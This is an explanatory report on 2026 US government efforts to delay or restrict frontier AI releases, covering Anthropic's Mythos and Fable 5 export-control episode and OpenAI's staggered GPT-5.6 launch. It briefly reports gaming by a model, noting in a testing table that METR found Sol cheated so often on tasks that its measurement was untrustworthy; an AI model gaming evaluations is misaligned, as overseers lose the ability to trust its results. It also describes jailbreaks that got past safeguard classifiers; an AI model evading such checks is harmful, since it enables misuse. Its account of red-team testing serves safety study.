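# Government requests to delay or stagger frontier AI model releases on national security grounds

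## What does it mean for a government to ask for a model's release to be delayed?

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations whose names it had shared with the US government. The government had asked OpenAI to start with this limited release, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

In such a request, officials ask a developer to postpone a model's release or to release it to one group of users at a time. The developer may refuse without facing a formal legal penalty. How much the request can achieve depends on how companies release AI models.

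The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that this threshold shifts with each new model. It counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models.

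### How a model reaches the public

A model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called weights. A developer can keep that file on servers it controls and let customers use the model over the internet, an arrangement called API (application programming interface) access. The developer can then add or drop customers, tighten a filter or switch the whole service off. It can also provide access through a cloud company. In April 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered an Anthropic model to selected organisations only, as a "gated research preview" (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

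Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. A staged release, in which successive groups of users get a model over time, therefore works only while the weights stay private. Some developers release a model first and publish its weights later. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it launched on 14 August 2026, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A government could usefully have asked Z.ai to wait during the interval, but not after the weights were public.

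An ordinary launch has four steps: internal use, outside testing, a limited preview for selected customers, and general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model. According to Anthropic's published account of its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had not held such a review for earlier models. It also gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, which examined its hacking skill, its relevance to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, its capacity to manipulate people and the risk of losing control of it. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic opened the limited preview, but it did not go on to general availability.

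Officials can intervene at any step after internal use begins. They can test the model before outsiders get it, or try to influence who joins the preview and how long it lasts. They can still seek a model's withdrawal once it is on general sale, but unlike a delay before release, withdrawal takes away a product that businesses have already built on. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models already on sale.

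Six parts of the US government recur in these episodes:

- The Department of Commerce deals with trade, industry and technical standards.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), inside Commerce, runs export controls and decides which technology needs a licence to leave the country.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also inside Commerce, tests AI models; since autumn 2026 it has carried the name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
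- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's electronic intelligence service, with long experience of both breaking into computer systems and protecting them.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of power, water and similar services.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy among the others.

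### From a conversation to a licence

These bodies can intervene in a release much more forcefully in some cases than in others, and a conversation is at the mild end. About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms. They asked how secure the models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. In a call like that, a company has no request to refuse, but it learns what worries the officials.

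A developer can refuse a request to delay a release and launch on the planned day without legal penalty. But the officials who ask may also be its customers, regulators or opponents in court. Anthropic was in this position by the spring of 2026. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually given to foreign adversaries, after talks over military use of its models broke down. A company in that position would weigh a polite request differently from one with no such dispute.

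A voluntary review replaces the single request with a standing arrangement whose terms developers know in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, went further and called for a framework under which the government could examine the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Refusal is lawful here too. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick found that the order sets no penalty for a developer that opts out and gives no authority to block its release. They wrote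 that such a developer faces "commercial and reputational consequences, not legal ones". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review would have a gap if a major developer declined to take part.

An order directs a company to do something under a legal power the government says it already has. A company that disobeys risks civil or criminal penalties. It can instead negotiate, or comply and challenge the order in court.

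Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it, whereas milder measures allow release unless somebody acts to stop it. If officials do nothing, the model can't legally be released, and a developer that releases it anyway breaks the law. The United States regulates medicines this way, and Tech Policy Press reported that some administration officials spoke publicly in the spring of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

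These distinctions concern legal force, and the pressure on a company may not match them closely. The Center for American Progress argues that an order against one developer acts as an implicit threat behind every later request to the others, and that the result is de facto licensing. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the White House rejected the idea that it was overseeing all new models, saying that this would chill "free speech and innovation". Both can be right, because the Center is describing incentives and the White House is describing legal text.

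### Why software flaws set this off

Almost all large programs contain mistakes, and a few let an outsider crash the program or take over the machine it runs on. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability and a working method of abusing it an exploit. A vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about is a zero-day. Finding one and building an exploit for it used to take skills that few people had, which protected everybody else. A model that does this work cheaply removes that protection. The same model can also help the software's owners find and fix the vulnerability, so it matters a lot who gets to use the model first.

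Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with figures that alarmed people well outside computer security. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that people choose for its security. When an OpenBSD machine received a message acknowledging a range of data, it checked where the range ended but didn't properly check where it began. An attacker could pick a starting number so far out that the machine's arithmetic overflowed. The machine then treated that number as both below one mark and above another, which should be impossible, and crashed. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

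The larger improvement was in building exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could exploit vulnerabilities in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had fixed in the next version. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, the team ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. The team wrote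 that nobody had trained the model to do any of this and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and outsiders could check only a small part of them because the company withheld the details of flaws that others had yet to fix. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had held them. Human reviewers it hired agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provided firmer evidence by running the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported. Anthropic later described Claude Fable 5.1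 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of anything it had released.

### A limit that Anthropic chose

Anthropic imposed the first restriction without a government request when it decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It says its own safety policy did not require this either. Its reason was that the vulnerabilities the model had found would take time to fix. Over 99 per cent were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, because people confirm vulnerabilities and write and distribute repairs far more slowly than the model finds new flaws. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might gain in the short run if developers released them carelessly.

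Anthropic gave defenders early access to the model through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received it for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It would consider releasing models this strong more widely only once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model first.

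On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury to warn them about the model (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026, *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*). Ten days later, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials feared Mythos, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies also wanted to use it. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later criticized the way Anthropic had raised the alarm. He said Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but granted that there was some truth in the warning (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

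The government went beyond talking at the end of April, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that had access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two grounds. The first was misuse, a worry with some basis, since a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission on the day of the launch. The second, which has little to do with protecting the public from hackers, was that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, whose users included the NSA. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new participants with officials.

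OpenAI took a different approach. It had put GPT-5.5 on general release in late April, with filters that block most hacking requests, and on 7 May it opened a limited preview of a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the variant, the top of three levels of access, as mainly more permissive; it was not meant to be much more capable. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. The version for vetted defenders will write the exploit but will not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both, for users whom OpenAI has checked more thoroughly and monitors more closely. OpenAI wrote that conversations with federal and state security officials had informed the design.

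Anthropic kept its whole model from the public, while OpenAI sold its model to everyone and blocked only help with attacks, so the safety of OpenAI's approach depends on how well its filters work. The two models had similar raw skill. GPT-5.5 completed the British institute's 32-step attack in two of ten runs and Mythos completed it in three, a difference that means very little with so few runs.

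On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, a larger expansion than it had first proposed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with Anthropic's partners, the software industry and the US government. By the time of the expansion, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Neither side has explained whether the White House's objection delayed the expansion or Anthropic would have needed those weeks anyway.

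## What happened when the US government asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6?

US officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the government's first such request to an American AI company. The White House had objected to wider access to Anthropic's Mythos only after the company had opened its preview. OpenAI agreed to the request, and the general public got the model 13 days after the first customers did.

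### From the talks to the launch

OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials for weeks, since before Anthropic took its two newest models offline in mid-June. OpenAI may not have planned any restriction at first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that the company paused a general rollout at the White House's request. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios.

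In the week of 22 June, OpenAI told officials that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Gizmodo, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that Lutnick advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model first. Commerce was not one of the two offices that made the request, so OpenAI could satisfy the White House and still face an objection from Lutnick.

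Altman told staff about the limited preview at a question-and-answer session that same Wednesday and followed up with a memo on Thursday 25 June. The Information broke the story that day. Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well.

On Friday 26 June, OpenAI opened the preview of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper middle tier; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. O'Brien, of the Associated Press, reported roughly 20 approved customers, none of which OpenAI had named. They could use the models through OpenAI's API or its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the models were also available through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

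A source told Axios on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and most outlets reported this on 8 July. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the public that Thursday. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* noted that the company also began expanding the preview globally right away. The models became generally available on 9 July.

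The clearance came 11 days after the preview opened, and the public launch came 15 days after Altman's conversation with Lutnick. It is less clear how long the request delayed the launch. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, the delay was 13 days. But the company had not announced a launch date. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI still had two weeks of human testing to do, so it might have needed some of that time anyway.

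### Who chose the customers

Altman's memo and OpenAI's public announcement differ on who controlled access. According to The Information, Altman wrote in the memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", which would let officials keep a company out. The announcement the next day described a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". By that account, OpenAI chose the partners itself and told officials who they were.

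At a briefing on 26 June, OpenAI's executives said the company had sent the government a list of names and received feedback on it. They said they could not share how the White House was approving customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a WIRED report. This exchange went well beyond informing officials, since a company has little use for feedback on a list it has already settled. Roytburg and Nolan also reported that OpenAI said customers needed government clearance. The evidence therefore favours the account in Altman's memo, and the announcement seems to describe the same procedure in milder terms.

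It is less clear how much the feedback constrained OpenAI. If OpenAI dropped a customer after officials objected, the officials had a veto in practice. None of these accounts describes OpenAI dropping a customer after an objection or admitting a customer despite one.

After the news of the clearance, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official said that testing and meetings with government experts were also voluntary. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). OpenAI needed no formal permission, as the official said, but it still waited until it believed it had the government's consent.

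### What the tests found

A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, by Gold for CNN, reported that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's own figures are broadly consistent with this. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

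OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI rated all three models High and none Critical in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the preview.

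OpenAI based the second judgement mainly on an internal test in which Sol spent days attacking widely used, hardened software, including web browsers. Sol found credible memory flaws and turned some of them into building blocks for an exploit. It got further with one flaw than GPT-5.5, which had only crashed the program. But Sol never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI attributed to poor choices about which of its many leads to pursue. The company cautioned that all such tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities, because longer runs or better tools might produce stronger results.

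OpenAI had already given GPT-5.5 the same High rating as GPT-5.6 and put it on general sale, so the officials were applying a different standard from the company's. The preview also kept Luna from the public for two weeks, although it scored lower on OpenAI's set of hacking challenges than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. On 22 June, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its variant for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) remarked on how little political resistance that model met, although it rivalled Mythos, most likely because OpenAI offered it only to defenders it had vetted.

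CAISI tested GPT-5.6 for the US government, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. CAISI's results are not public, possibly because of a White House order. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) dates that order to early June, but this is thin evidence from a little-known site.

Outside groups also tested the model. OpenAI summarised their results in its preview card and in the fuller *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which it published on launch day. Several groups looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests.

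| Tester | What it examined | Main result for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, jailbreaks, sabotage of safety research | Completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 runs |
| Irregular, a security company | Attacks on current software and devices | Solved 19 of 197 challenges in its newest test; overall level with GPT-5.5 or slightly above |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Biology that could help make weapons | Highest scores so far on several expert-level tests |
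| METR, an AI evaluation group | Long software tasks and automated AI research | Cheated so often that METR did not trust its main measurement |
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Deception and sabotage | No sign of substantially greater catastrophic risk than earlier models |
| Four private teams | Universal jailbreaks | OpenAI fixed every reported weakness before launch |

The British result gives the most direct comparison because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had gone through the same simulation, succeeding two and three times respectively. Even with so few runs, Sol's seven successes support the officials' view that it belonged with Mythos. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences once it was inside them, but warned that real networks are larger and more complex than the simulation. OpenAI left these figures out of the preview card, so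 the public first saw them on the day it got access to the model.

### What changed before the launch

OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited hacking requests. For Sol and Terra, it also added activation classifiers, programs that monitor a model's internal signals as it writes. If the signals suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it. On all three models, a fast filter sends conversations about hacking or dangerous biology to a reasoning model, which can stop an answer. Repeated suspicious activity leads to a review of the user's account.

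OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks to find weaknesses. The best universal jailbreak it found let Sol complete 83 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off and 10 per cent with it on. Further fixes reduced the second figure to zero. These results covered one known attack and were already in the preview card, so they cannot have come from the preview period.

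According to Smillie, Altman said on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks with the administration, but gave no details. Differences between the two system cards suggest what some of those changes may have been. OpenAI wrote in the later card that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model. Vetted individual defenders would have to turn on stronger account security to keep their access to the most capable cyber models. OpenAI also announced extra steps to keep out high-risk organisations and countries.

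OpenAI presented the stricter blocking as its own cautious starting point, which it would adjust with experience. It may have tightened the filters because US officials asked, but no public document connects the two. OpenAI's monitoring did not measurably improve, as it caught 81.6 per cent of the high-risk cyber examples in the preview card and 80.6 per cent in the final one. The capability scores that appear in both cards do not suggest that OpenAI retrained the models in between.

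Of all the government testers, the UK AI Security Institute had the best-documented influence on the safeguards. Over several rounds, it reported jailbreaks and OpenAI repaired the system in response. The institute had unusually deep access, including the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that enforced it. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific flaws before launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The US clearance therefore did not mean that the safeguards could withstand expert attack.

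### Why OpenAI agreed, and who objected

Altman told staff that OpenAI agreed to a limited preview because it was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, and the company's announcement gave the same reason. OpenAI also wanted to help officials design a repeatable process for later models. Refusing was clearly risky, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, which then took its newest models offline for everyone.

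OpenAI complied under protest. In a memo, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model", and the company wrote publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default". It objected that restricted access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI's tests lend this argument some support, since they suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. But the preview could include defenders, and OpenAI also said that the model's jump in ability justified a phased release.

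The request also went further than the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June, 24 days before the preview. At their briefing, OpenAI's executives said that the voluntary framework the order called for did not exist yet. Officials were therefore asking for a restriction before anyone had settled the procedure, and OpenAI could not give a fixed end date. Officials were also involved in choosing individual customers, which The Next Web (2026) called a step beyond the review that the order had established.

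Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, accused the administration of deciding company by company who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement that O'Brien quoted. She was largely right about process, because officials had published no criteria for choosing customers and a rejected customer had nowhere to appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

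Some of Trump's allies disliked the restriction for a different reason. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to seek victory in the AI race through innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). His objection would apply even if the restriction had the clear rules that Trahan said were missing.

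Altman was more conciliatory once the model was out. On 9 July he told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and guessed that OpenAI's next release would go much more smoothly.

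## What happened when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The models had been offline for nearly two weeks when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June.

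### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with what *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model. Among the most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. An older Claude Opus model answered the blocked requests instead. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that, in early data, at least 95 per cent of sessions ran entirely on Fable's own answers.

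Only these safeguards kept the public from doing with Fable what vetted defenders could do with Mythos, so officials had reason to worry about any way around them.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who had access to the earlier Mythos Preview. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the company, denied any link to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened export controls over this access about two weeks before imposing them. The Washington Post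 reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

Accounts differ on whether officials also asked Anthropic to postpone the June launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection. But an official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its new models and that the company had declined. A commentary in Lawfare repeats the official's claim. If the official is right, the request to OpenAI two weeks later was not the first of its kind.

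### Friday 12 June

The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan got this account from people familiar with Amazon, but a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

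Officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and afterwards felt they had "proof", according to the Politico report *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable voluntarily and work with the government on the weakness. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

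The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade the company and used export controls as a last resort. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details. Both accounts could be largely true, since the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline, which left time for long calls. Still, the order came only about a day after Jassy called Bessent.

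The order was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners inside the United States because export rules treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes treating online access to a model as an export as novel. An Anthropic customer went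 to court over the order.

Under the order, Americans could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company also employed foreign nationals who needed the models for their work. By about 10 p.m. on Fable 5's fourth day on sale, Anthropic had disabled both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

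### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the affair a misunderstanding and said that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

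Anthropic then tested whether Fable had given the researchers anything they couldn't have obtained elsewhere. It found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had gotten Fable to do routine defensive work that the company had blocked only as a precaution.

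Outside specialists largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, O'Brien reported. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking officials to lift the order (PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*).

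Officials were apparently worried about what else someone might get past the safeguards. A narrow bypass does not show that the classifiers would fail against a far more dangerous request, but nobody could rule that out in a day. Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and it relied on several layers of defence and on monitoring to catch misuse. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

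David Sacks, Trump's adviser, made the same argument. He wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He also complained that Anthropic had alarmed Washington about Mythos. That helps explain why officials reacted so strongly in June, but it is irrelevant to whether Amazon's researchers had reached the dangerous abilities Anthropic had warned about. The published evidence suggests they had not.

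The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Concern about Chinese access may explain it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the order. The claim rests on one unnamed source, but it is consistent with the earlier dispute over the Korean company.

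### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The members asked whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order. According to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials in the following days, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction.

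Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its limited preview. He wrote to Brown that Anthropic would not need a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

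Fable 5 remained under the full restriction. The model with fewer safeguards returned first because Commerce could name everyone who would get it. Commerce had in effect turned its ban on foreign nationals into a list of approved customers, much like the one OpenAI was discussing with the White House that week.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that specific technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often when users are writing and repairing software.

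CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". A favourable view of the old safeguards would support the company's claim that the original weakness was minor, but this account of the findings comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI.

On 30 June, Lutnick told Brown that neither model needed a licence any longer. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risk", the risk that prohibited users would get the models, and several commitments from Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable became available again on 1 July.

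Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It said it would give government testers early access to its safeguards and to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, have staff work alongside the testers, and supply computing power for government testing and research. It presented this partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, but Commerce had imposed the order over two existing models and lifted it after receiving promises about later ones.

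Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale might have given the two sides a more useful question to debate on 12 June than whether the jailbreak was "narrow". But they would still have had to agree on the scores, and the NSA and Anthropic had drawn opposite conclusions from the same research.

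### What Kessler told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He testified that it had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal sign-off, as S&P Global (2026) reported. This lets BIS act quickly, but it also means that no other department had to examine Commerce's reasoning before Anthropic lost the right to sell its newest product abroad.

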